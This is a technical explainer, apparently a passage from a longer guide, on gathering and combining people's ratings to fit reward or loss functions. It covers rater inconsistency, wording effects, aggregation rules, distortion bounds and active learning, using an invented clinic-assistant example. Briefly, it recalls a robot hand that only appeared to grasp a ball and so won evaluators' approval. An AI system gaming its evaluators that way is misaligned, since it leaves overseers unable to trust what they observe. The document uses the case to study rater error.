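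The paper's best-known result concerns PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. It reports that removing highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. However, the 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall mean by only half the gap, about 6.6 points. In an appendix simulation that drew five raters at a time, the verdict differed from the full pool's on 17 requests when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The paper does not explain how 18.6% follows from these counts.

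This analysis also uses "inconsistent" in a special sense. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. A careful rater who finds one privacy request trivial and another alarming would therefore count as inconsistent too. The raters with the lowest variation also gave the highest harm ratings, so removing the rest makes the panel stricter. It is unknown whether this makes the panel more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

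Repeated questions are a cleaner test. For routine work, the paper recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their first answer. It estimates that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Judging an individual rater takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items. The clinic's form has only six questions, so the clinic could resend a few of them some weeks later and estimate the lapses of the group, but not of any one patient.

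### What a change of wording does

People can react to how a question describes a behaviour as well as to the behaviour itself. In the classic demonstration that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people chose differently when given a survival rate of 90% than when given a mortality rate of 10%, although the two rates state the same fact. The clinic's form could have the same problem, since "makes half the changes without asking" could also be worded as "asks about half the changes".

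PluriHarms contains three pairs of differently worded requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The evidence is limited to three pairs and relies on one researcher's opinion that they were equivalent. The gaps also include ordinary lapses, which can't be separated from the effect of wording because no rater saw the same version twice.

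Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran an experiment in which only the question changed. Participants first learned the rules and points of a simple game about driving a delivery vehicle across a grid, then compared pairs of routes. Because everyone had learned the same points, the researchers could compare the answers with two known standards. One was the total points collected along a route. The other was *regret*, the amount by which a route's decisions fell short of the best available ones. The two can differ, just as buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

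Three groups of nine people each answered a different question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and its answers moved significantly towards the points total (p < 0.05). The third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and its answers moved slightly, but not significantly, towards regret.

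In a second version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place, and each group had ten people. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect in the intended direction. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people consider both the points on a route and the prospects from where it ended. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it moved answers significantly towards regret, which was unintended. Across the two versions, one of the four intended effects was significant. With groups this small, the other three results cannot rule out a moderate effect, and the unintended result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

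Stronger interventions had clearer effects. When the researchers taught people to calculate either standard, with ten people per group, the participants' answers moved significantly towards that standard (p < 0.01). When people learned the method in one game and then judged routes in another, the effect remained for the points total but disappeared for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them.

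The clinic can't fully copy this design because nobody knows the true losses to check the answers against. It could still randomly split its patients in half and give each half a different wording. "How much would you like this assistant?" may make patients think about convenience, while "How bad would it be if the assistant did this?" may make them think about harm. If the halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording matters. That difference wouldn't show which wording comes closer to L. To judge that, the clinic would first have to decide whether it wants to measure inconvenience, wrongdoing or both.

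### Answers with nothing at stake

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they do when the choice is real. Economists study it because they often have to value things that nobody buys, such as a cleaner river. They ask one group what they would pay and have another group actually pay, then divide the average stated amount by the average payment. If the first group says £30 on average and the second pays £20, the ratio is 1.5. The extra £10 is a systematic error, so surveying more people would not remove it.

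Ratios like this don't carry over directly to a loss scale, where the bias could go either way. A patient filling in a form may not mind her details going to other clinics because no file will actually be sent. Another may condemn any sharing on principle, then welcome it when it gets her an earlier appointment. A reversal of this kind occurred in the staged game show, one of the trolley-problem studies. The kidney studies have the same weakness, because their participants were members of the public deciding about imaginary patients.

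People can also answer differently when they are told their answers will have consequences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system adjusted their responses, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. A patient who knows her form will shape the assistant may exaggerate a complaint to make sure it counts.

The clinic could measure the bias itself by running one of the rated assistants for a month with patients who agree to it, then asking them to rate it again. Suppose their mean rating of the assistant that passes on all their details was 0.40 in the questionnaire and 0.55 after the month of use. The difference of 0.15 would be three times the standard error of a mean from 16 raters. This only works for behaviours that are safe to try. The clinic can't cancel urgent treatments to see how patients would rate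 that, so it has to rely on hypothetical answers for the most serious behaviours.

### When raters misjudge the behaviour

An attentive, consistent and sincere rater can still be wrong about what the system did. Evaluators made this mistake when they approved of a robot hand that only seemed to be holding a ball. If many raters share a false belief, asking more raters does not help. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré propose modelling the rater's belief and treating the rating as a judgment of the behaviour she thought she saw. The evaluators' approval is then evidence that grasping the ball is good.

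Their theory describes each behaviour by features. Let f_j(*b*) be how strongly feature *j* is really present in behaviour *b*, g_j(*b*) how strongly the rater believes it is present, and w_j how much she values it. The true value of the behaviour and her answer are then

value(*b*) = Σ_j f_j(*b*) w_j and answer(*b*) = Σ_j g_j(*b*) w_j.

Designers who know g can solve the second equation for the weights w and put them into the first.

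In the paper's first example, a child called Alice scores four stories and perceives all the features correctly. Higher scores are better, unlike losses.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Tripling the row for story 2 and subtracting the row for story 4 leaves only the moral lessons term, so its weight is 3 − 4 = −1. The other rows then give weights of 2 for non-linear telling, 1 for scariness and −2 for rule-breaking. These four answers are enough to predict Alice's score for any story made of these features.

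The calculation assumes that the answers are exact, and it can amplify any errors in them. The weight of rule-breaking equals the first score, minus three times the second, plus the fourth. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the weight's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √11, or about 0.66. Designers who want to use the method would still need repeated answers, or more items than features.

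In a second example, the evaluator has a false belief. She scores four pieces of computer code and doesn't notice that one has a security vulnerability. She believes none of them has one, so g is zero for that feature in all four, and her scores contain no information about its weight. A function that rewards vulnerabilities fits her scores as well as one that punishes them. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that she does notice solves the problem, even though she still misreads the earlier one. In general, the scores contain enough information if the real features of every behaviour are a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believes the rated items have.

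The same reading applies to the clinic's rating of 0.40 for passing on all the details. If patients imagine that only a doctor will open the file, the rating covers the faster appointment and a doctor's glance at their records, but not how they would feel about a receptionist reading them. Designers who assume that patients were rating what really happens would conclude that they don't mind receptionists reading the file. Adding one more description, saying that reception staff can read the file, would let the designers estimate the missing weight.

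All this requires designers to know what raters believe, which they rarely do in detail. Lang and Forré relax the requirement through *covering*, which allows the designers' model of beliefs to differ from the real one if it can represent every pairing of true values and answers that the real one allows. If the answers also leave no ambiguity within this broader model, the inference is still correct. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and they do not test the idea. A clinic can start more simply by asking patients after each rating what they think happens to their details.

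## Combining the answers of people who disagree

Careful wording brings each answer closer to what the patient thinks, but it does not make patients agree. The clinic's mean rating of 0.40 for passing on all the details could come from patients who all gave 0.40, or from half who gave 0.10 and half who gave 0.70. To get one preference loss for everybody, the clinic needs a rule for combining the individual losses. Choosing a rule settles whether a serious harm to some patients outweighs a small convenience for others, even if nobody discusses that question. The clinic can use statistics to estimate how precisely it knows a rule's result, but not to answer that question.

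### Mean, median, majority and worst-off

Suppose two assistants differ only in how they announce a changed appointment. Assistant A sends a text message, and assistant B calls. Slightly more than half of the patients find the calls a little annoying. The others tend to miss text messages, so they would lose appointments with assistant A. The numbers are again invented.

| | Loss of A | Loss of B |
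|---|---|---|
| 51% of patients | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 49% of patients | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.543 | 0.202 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Worst-off group | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The larger group finds A better by 0.1, and the smaller group finds B better by 0.8. Majority choice and the median both select A. The mean selects B, because the smaller group's advantage from B contributes 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.392 to the average, while the larger group's advantage from A contributes only 0.51 × 0.1 = 0.051. The worst-off group's loss is also lower under B.

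The mean reflects how much people mind, but it assumes that 0.1 is the same amount on every patient's scale, and it gives patients a reason to exaggerate. The median is much less sensitive to extreme answers. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which uses a panel of language models to score political positions, adopts the median so that one model that badly misreads a case cannot distort the result. This helps when the outlying rater has made a mistake, but here the outliers are the patients who lose appointments, and all of them could raise their rating of A to 1 without changing A's median rating.

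Majority choice discards even more, since a majority of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. Developers still often keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting a reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted model then ranks outputs by how many pairwise majority votes they win, a voting method called the Copeland rule.

Minimising the loss of the worst-off group protects smaller groups, but someone has to define the groups. If every patient counts as a group, one careless rating of 1 can rule out a behaviour, and adding raters can raise the maximum loss but never lower it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) shows the effect with two raters, who scored language models' advice for losing sight of the user's goal. The share of answers above the threshold was 7.2% under the lower of the two scores, 7.8% under their mean and 15.5% under the higher. The overall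 order of the models hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first under the lower score and the mean with a rate of 0.0%, fell behind DeepSeek-R1 under the higher score, with 1.7% against 0.4%.

Other rules fall between maximising the mean utility and maximising the utility of the worst-off person. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everybody a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have a mean of 2, but *Nash welfare*, which multiplies the utilities, ranks the first response higher because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

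### Disagreement that is not error

Some disagreement between raters seems to reflect different judgements rather than mistakes, so choosing a rule for combining their answers is more than a technical matter of removing noise. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tests this with HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labelled posts, for example as hateful or offensive, and highlighted the words behind their decision. If annotators disagreed because some had misread a post, they should have highlighted different words. But on disputed posts, the highlights of pairs who chose different labels overlapped about as much (0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1) as those of pairs who chose the same label (0.568). Many annotators had apparently seen the same evidence but drawn the line between labels in different places. Three models trained on the data gave the majority's label on about 70%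 of the disputed posts.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that majority voting treats disagreement between annotators as noise and so removes minority views, particularly in judgements of toxicity and safety. Often there is no clear majority. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, so for about half of them, a majority vote of the experts depends on how the analyst breaks ties.

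### The same choices from different populations

A clinic that collects comparisons may be unable to work out the mean loss. If patients always choose the assistant that is better for them, 51% choose A. The clinic would see the same result if those 51% found A better by 0.8 and the other 49% found B better by only 0.1, even though A would then have a much lower mean loss than B.

Random errors in the answers help a little, because in the Bradley-Terry model people make more mistakes when the difference is small. At k = 10, patients who find A better by 0.1 choose it 73% of the time, while patients who find B better by 0.8 choose B almost every time. Only 37% of choices go to A, so most observed choices favour B, as the mean does.

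The errors do not reveal enough in general, though. Imagine three populations, all with k = 10:

- 68.4% find A better by 0.1 and 31.6% find B better by 0.8, so B has the lower mean loss by 0.18.
- The shares are the same but A and B have swapped places, so A has the lower mean loss by 0.18.
- Nobody minds either way.

In all three populations, half of the choices go to A. If each patient answers once, the data look like tosses of a fair coin, however many patients take part. Halpern and colleagues explain that such populations exist whenever the probability of a choice is not linear in the difference in utility, even with only two responses to compare.

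If each person makes only one comparison, we cannot distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split equally between two camps with strong opposite views. Halpern and colleagues survey research showing that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of views in the population, under mild conditions on the structure of preferences.

### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's *distortion*. Each person's reward for an output is between 0 and 1, equal to 1 minus their loss. The distortion is the highest mean reward any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the mean reward of the policy the method selects. This ratio is calculated with unlimited data, for the population for which it is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 5 means that people might get only a fifth of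 the reward they could have had.

Their lower bound is

D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

No method can guarantee a distortion below D if people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards and a common k, each person answers one comparison, and there are many possible outputs. If each person answers several comparisons, the bound still holds for methods that rarely select an output that loses a majority vote against every other output. D is 1.08 at k = 1 and 5.0 at k = 10. If people recognise the better option 99% of the time when the two options' rewards differ by as much as the scale allows, k is 4.6 and D is 2.34.

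The proof uses a small minority with a reward of 1 for one special output and 0 for all others. The majority gets no reward from the special output and a tiny reward from each of the others. At k = 10 and a tiny reward of 0.01, a minority of 4.8% makes every comparison split evenly, so no method can find the special output except by luck. The special output's mean reward is 0.048, five times that of any other output (0.0095). But on the clinic's scale these are losses of 0.952 and 0.990, so a large ratio in reward can correspond to a small difference in loss. The population of 68.4% and 31.6% is more worrying for a clinic, since a wrong guess raises the loss by 0.18.

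*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the lower bound. It searches for a policy that, averaged across people, wins at least half of its comparisons with every other permitted policy, including the one with the highest mean reward. This policy may pick among several outputs at random, and the method finds it without scoring each output. The logistic curve that links rewards to choices is at most D times as steep as a straight line from its middle to its end, which limits how far the chosen policy's mean reward can fall below the highest.

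RLHF does worse in theory. When every output has its own free score, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their average win rate against the sampled alternatives, which is the *Borda rule* from voting theory. Gölz and colleagues obtain these bounds:

| Method | Free choice of policy | Policy must stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D | at least D |
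| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | at most D²; at least about k when k is large | can grow exponentially with k |

The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve an output that the original model hardly ever produces. The fit is then accurate for that output but poor for the others, which are the ones the model has to choose among. If the designers also correlate the two outputs in each pair, Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can exceed any limit, even at a fixed k.

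These are worst-case results, so the method with the best guarantee does not always make the best choice. For example, Nash learning would select assistant A even if patients never chose wrongly, because it always selects an output that beats every other by majority. Nash learning also gives the clinic no loss to compare with a pass mark.

A guarantee about the population's mean reward gives little assurance about any one group within it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that achieves the factor D for every group on a list at once, even when groups overlap, by serving different outputs to different users. They tested it with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. Averaged over runs, their method's distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, against 1.28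 for Nash learning on the whole population and 1.12 for a coffee picked at random. Compared with the random pick, Nash learning raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. They chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, so the gain may not be the same size for other groups.

The clinic could do something similar by phoning the patients who miss text messages and texting the rest. This works because phoning one patient does not make another worse off, but it would not settle who gets the only free slot on Friday.

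### When a fit overrules everyone

Some conditions on a rule for combining preferences seem too weak to dispute. *Pareto optimality* requires the fitted function to rank behaviour A above behaviour B if everybody prefers A. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the function to reproduce the majority's preferences if they form a consistent ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that rewards that are weighted sums of features, fitted by minimising a total penalty for comparisons ranked wrongly, can violate even Pareto optimality. This includes the standard Bradley-Terry fit.

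*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure using an example with a single rater. Her reward could be, for instance, 0.5 times the first feature plus the second.

| Behaviour (features) | Her reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| P (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Q (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| R (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

She prefers R to Q, but the fit ranks Q above R. The designers have limited the squares of the two weights to a total of 1, so a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the other. Two of the three comparisons, P against Q and P against R, depend almost entirely on the first feature, so the fit puts nearly all the weight there and gets the small difference between Q and R backwards. When there are several raters, their disagreements can limit the weights in much the same way without any explicit restriction.

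A more flexible function does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both conditions can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree. Pareto optimality can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters are suitably bounded. The proofs construct particular sets of behaviours, so they don't show how often real reward models fail in this way. Large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy consider Pareto optimality more important when the "voters" are a few written principles, because a response could then score higher than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

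Ge and colleagues restore Pareto optimality by changing the data. For weighted sums of features, they prove that the fit satisfies this property if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and all have the same length, provided that at least two voters differ. Designers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but even coverage may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail under these conditions. Ge and colleagues obtain both properties with a modified Copeland rule, but it gives up the usual kind of fit.

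Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that designers should want majority consistency here. If just over half of the votes favour one direction and the rest favour another, majority consistency requires the function to follow the larger side completely, and to switch completely if a few votes change. For assistants A and B, it would require A.

Another weakness is that adding near-copies of one response changes the average win rates of the others, just as drawing that response more often does. The scores can therefore depend on how many paraphrases a model happened to write. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but designers must then decide which responses count as close.

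### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

All these rules produce a single ordering of behaviours. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have one. He starts from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Philosophers have proved that no complete ordering of such outcomes satisfies a certain set of conditions, each of which seems compelling.

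One of these theorems, which Eckersley takes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four populations:

- W: a million people with a very high welfare of 100.
- X: the same million at 101, plus a huge number of people at 1. Extra lives worth living, together with gains for everyone else, should not make things worse, so X is at least as good as W.
- Y: as many people as in X, all at 2. If the added group is large enough, equality should outweigh the loss to the fortunate million, so Y is at least as good as X.
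- Z: as many people as in Y, all at 3. Everyone is better off, so Z is better than Y.

It follows that Z is better than W. But many people also believe that some population with very high welfare is at least as good as a population of any size whose lives are barely worth living. If W is such a high-welfare population, it is at least as good as Z, and the judgements form a cycle.

Any function that gives every outcome a number also gives a complete ordering, so it must break one of the four conditions. Eckersley notes that learning the function from people does not avoid this, because their pairwise choices reflect the same conflict. He proposes two alternatives. One is a *partial order*, which may leave some pairs unranked, and he proves that it must leave at least two steps of such a circle undecided. The other assigns probabilities to different complete orderings. Every complete ordering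 breaks at least one of the *n* steps in a circle, so the probabilities of breaking each step add up to at least 1. At least one step must therefore have a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken, which is 25% for the circle above.

One reply is to give up a condition, as some philosophers do when they accept that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree about it. Another reply is that the clinic's patients are a fixed group, so theorems about who should exist do not apply to them. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and well-being, but for these he offers only a conjecture and some related results on fairness.

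Eckersley concedes that the largest difficulty with partial orders is that the system still has to act when they leave a case undecided. His options include doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, but he thinks none of them is ideal. If the designers average the loss over the possible orderings to get a decision, they end up with a single ordering again. His proposal therefore helps most where the system can pass undecided cases to somebody with the authority to settle them, and where waiting does little harm.

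The clinic could report how far patients disagree and refer disputed behaviours to its staff. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* reports disagreement about its political scores by publishing a range when raters diverge sharply. It measures divergence by the median distance from the median, which would be a poor choice for the clinic because that distance is zero for assistant A, where 51% of the patients sit exactly at the median. The share of patients whose rating exceeds the pass mark of 0.5 would show the conflict, since it is 49% for A and zero for B.

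### Who gets asked

The raters are usually people the developers can easily recruit. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used 550 raters, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom because of availability. Their answers were similar across the demographic groups recorded, but this is weak evidence about countries with few raters. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) observe that the relevant population for general-purpose models is typically ill-defined, because the training data come from varied and often undocumented groups. Social surveys, by contrast, aim to represent a stated population and weight the answers to match it.

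The clinic can weight groups of patients as it weighted the strata of its log. People over 65 might be 30% of its patients but only 10% of those who return the form. If they give an assistant a mean loss of 0.70 and the others give it 0.30, weighting raises the overall mean from 0.34 to 0.42. This assumes that the older patients who replied resemble those who did not, which is doubtful if the form was online.

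A representative sample would make clear whose average the clinic has measured, but the clinic would still have to decide who belongs in the population. Relatives who manage appointments and receptionists who take the calls also have a stake in how the assistant behaves. The clinic would also need to oversample small groups of patients, as with the rare hazards in the log. Even with a complete and accurate census, 51% of patients would be on one side and 49% on the other, and the clinic would have to choose between A and B.

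## Fitting a loss function and choosing the next question

Suppose the clinic settles on the mean, so that each of its six behaviours has a single rating. The designers still have to use these six ratings to estimate ratings for the rest of the square. Every way of doing this makes an assumption about the behaviours nobody rated, and the six ratings may be the same whether that assumption is true or false.

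### Weighted sums of features

The simplest fit gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the contributions:

L̂(*a*, *d*) = w₀ + w₁*a* + w₂*d*.

The designers choose the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors at the rated behaviours. The loss is 0.70 at (0, 0) and falls by 0.30 when either share goes from 0 to 1, so the fit is the plane

0.7 − 0.3*a* − 0.3*d*.

It matches all six ratings exactly. At (1, 1) it predicts a loss of 0.1, the lowest anywhere in the square.

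Fitting a weighted sum means assuming that a change in one feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. The philosopher Shelly Kagan called a version of this assumption "the additive fallacy" in 1988. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from kidney allocation, where the assumption would fail for someone who cares more about a patient's dependents if the patient is young.

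The usual remedy is to add more terms, here *a*², *d*² and the product *ad*, which lets the effect of one share depend on the other. In the clinic's case, the six ratings determine all six weights in the longer formula, and the three new weights come out as zero, so the result doesn't change. The designers could honestly report that they had looked for an interaction between the two shares and found none.

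### Another loss that fits the same ratings

Now consider the function

0.7 − 0.3*a* − 0.3*d* + 0.9*ad*(*a* + *d* − 1).

The extra term is zero whenever *a* = 0, *d* = 0 or *a* + *d* = 1, and every rated behaviour meets at least one of these conditions. So this function matches the six ratings perfectly, as the plane does. But at (1, 1) it gives a loss of 1.0, the worst possible.

From here on, the second function is the true loss. Patients like an assistant that books without asking, and they like one that shares their details, but they are appalled by one that does both without limit. Larger models can be just as ambiguous. Cao and Bayati (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons* that when a model has about as many features as training examples, fundamentally different fits can perform equally well in testing.

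### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process drops the fixed formula and assumes only that similar behaviours have similar losses. The designers choose a *kernel*, a function that gives the correlation they expect between the losses of any two behaviours. They also choose a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s* for the loss of a behaviour before they have seen any ratings. If the ratings *y* are exact, the prediction for an unrated behaviour and its standard deviation are

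*m* + cᵀK⁻¹(*y* − *m*) and *s*√(1 − cᵀK⁻¹c).

K is the table of correlations among the rated behaviours, and c lists the correlations between the unrated behaviour and each rated one. When the unrated behaviour is far from all the rated ones, c is close to zero, so the prediction returns to *m* and the uncertainty to *s*.

This is an advantage over the plane, which gives 0.1 at (1, 1) without any warning. But the size of the warning depends on the kernel. The table shows results for the clinic with *m* = 0.5, *s* = 0.25 and a common bell-shaped kernel, for two rates at which correlation falls with distance.

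| Correlation between behaviours 0.5 apart | Prediction at (1, 1) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The true loss of 1.0 is a little over two standard deviations from the prediction under the first setting, which is surprising but possible, and twelve under the second. Designers often choose between such settings by picking the one that makes the ratings most probable. The clinic's ratings lie on a plane, which is very smooth, so their likelihood is about 40 times higher under the second setting. This standard procedure would therefore select the setting whose prediction is far from the true loss but has a small standard deviation. The standard deviation measures uncertainty about the loss assuming the kernel is right, and leaves out uncertainty about the kernel.

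### Reward models on top of a language model

Scenarios written as free text have no short list of features, but a language model can convert each one into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the text internally. Designers then train a small network to turn the embedding into a score. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train several small networks on its embeddings. The mean of the networks' scores is the estimated reward, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

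This method assumes that unrated behaviours deserve scores similar to those of rated behaviours whose descriptions have similar embeddings. This often helps, because a rating of "sends the patient's file to another clinic" will probably carry over to "forwards medical records elsewhere", although the two share hardly any words. But if the language model gives almost the same embedding to "asks before moving the appointment" and "asks after moving the appointment", every small network will give the two similar scores. Because the networks agree, these scores will look certain even if they are wrong.

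### Asking where the fits disagree

Designers can use the first answers to choose the next question. They can fit several plausible loss functions to those answers, then ask about the behaviour for which the functions' values differ most. This is called *adaptive questioning*, or active learning.

The clinic's two functions differ by 0.9*ad*(*a* + *d* − 1), which is largest at (1, 1), where both Gaussian processes are also most uncertain. So the clinic asks patients about an assistant that makes every change without asking and passes on all their details, and the mean rating is 1.0. With 16 raters, the standard error is 0.05, so this rating rules out the plane, which gives 0.1 there. For any number *c*, the plane plus *c* times *ad*(*a* + *d* − 1) fits the first six ratings, but it gives 0.1 + *c* at (1, 1), so only values of *c* near 0.9 also fit the new rating.

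Many other functions also fit all seven ratings, including the one obtained by replacing *ad* with *a*²*d*² in the extra term. This function differs most from the true loss at *d* = 2/3 and *a* = 1 (or *d* = 1 and *a* = 2/3), where it gives 0.47 and the true loss is 0.60. The clinic's pass mark of 0.5 lies between these two values, so this is a good place for the eighth question.

If patients make choices instead of giving ratings, designers need a more careful measure of disagreement, because a question can have an unpredictable answer and still be useless. A common measure is the expected information gain:

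H(answer) − average over the candidate functions of H(answer, if that candidate is true).

H is *entropy*, the unpredictability of the answer in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose the clinic considers its two functions equally plausible and asks a patient to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both functions give both assistants a loss of 0.40, so they predict an even split. The answer is as unpredictable as possible, but both terms equal 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If the clinic asks about (1, 1) against (0, 0) instead, with *k* = 10 in the Bradley-Terry model, the plane predicts that 99.8% of patients will choose (1, 1), and the true loss predicts 5%. The gain is 0.85 bits. Telling two equally plausible functions apart takes 1 bit, so one patient's choice is expected to provide most of the information needed.

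### Adaptive questioning from 2018 to 2026

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) used this measure to help designers choose reward functions. In its example, Alice wants a program to buy her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the right flight, but doesn't notice that she has set no penalty for overnight flights. When the available flights change, the program buys an overnight one. The paper's method would have asked her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her choice would reveal that she prefers to avoid flying overnight, even though neither flight is the best available.

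In tests with simulated users, these selected questions led to better decisions in new situations than random questions did. The method could recover a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features, even though the questions offered only weighted sums of features. This requires the candidates for the true reward to include functions with such interactions.

Choosing questions by information gain gives equal weight to every unknown in the function. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that many different functions lead to the same behaviour, so some questions resolve differences that don't affect behaviour. Their method picks the question expected to bring the remaining candidate functions closest to agreement on something the designers care about, such as the ranking of behaviours. If the clinic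 could only buy assistants with *a* + *d* of at most 1, its two functions would differ by no more than 0.03 on any assistant available, and a question about (1, 1) would be wasted. The paper reports improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that carry over to new settings. However, the designers must know in advance which behaviours will matter.

Results with language models are mixed. Melikidze and colleagues collected answers to each prompt from 30 models, then used the estimated rewards and their uncertainty to select one pair of answers per prompt for comparison. Their two new selection rules favour pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. Training on the selected pairs matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

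*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, asking about pairs with nearly equal rewards, and also reports gains over existing methods. The two recommendations may suit different purposes. In the Bradley-Terry model, a choice between near-equals gives the most information about the exact size of a small difference, while a pair with a wide gap gives a clear training example. People also change their minds most often about near-equals, as the repeated kidney questions showed, so a clinic that asks about them will probably need several answers to each question.

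Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from picking pairs by a rule based on uncertainty instead of at random. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons of the models' own latest outputs. The rule did not consistently raise the trained model's win rate against its starting version, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in general ability when they trained Gemma-2B, a small model, for harmlessness. They suggest that a modern model's own outputs are informative enough for random pairs to work well. Melikidze and colleagues had a more varied pool, which may have left more to gain from careful selection.

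Language models or reward models supplied the judgements in both studies, so neither study measures how many fewer human answers a clinic would need. The twentyfold increase in computing time would matter less to a clinic, because its scarcest resource is its patients' willingness to answer questions.

### When every candidate is wrong

Adaptive questioning can only find disagreements between the functions that the designers consider. Suppose the clinic considers only planes. Just one plane passes through the six ratings, so there is no disagreement to prompt a question about (1, 1). Adding squares and the product *ad* doesn't help, because the same plane is still the only candidate that fits. The method would stop while the estimate was wrong by 0.9.

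Keswani and colleagues studied less extreme versions of this problem with simulated people. They tested two adaptive methods against random questioning, with up to 50 comparisons and 3 to 15 features, and always fitted a weighted sum. When a simulated person's judgements included only a few interactions between features, the adaptive methods still beat random questions after 30 comparisons. Their advantage shrank as the questionnaire left out more of the features the person used. When the person followed if-then rules, such as giving priority to anyone over 50, the adaptive methods did about as well as random questions or worse if there were few features, and one of them did slightly better if there were many.

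A change of mind can have a similar effect. In some simulations with ten features, the person's preferences changed after 20 or 30 questions, and both adaptive methods then did no better than random questioning, or did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to investigate preferences the person no longer had. Random errors in individual answers were less harmful. The Gaussian process method kept its advantage even when these errors were large, but mostly lost it when the person's underlying weights varied from one question to the next.

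A simple precaution is to reserve some questions for behaviours drawn at random, whether or not the fits disagree about them. A surprising answer to one of these can expose an assumption that all the fits share.

### A kidney exchange from survey to allocation

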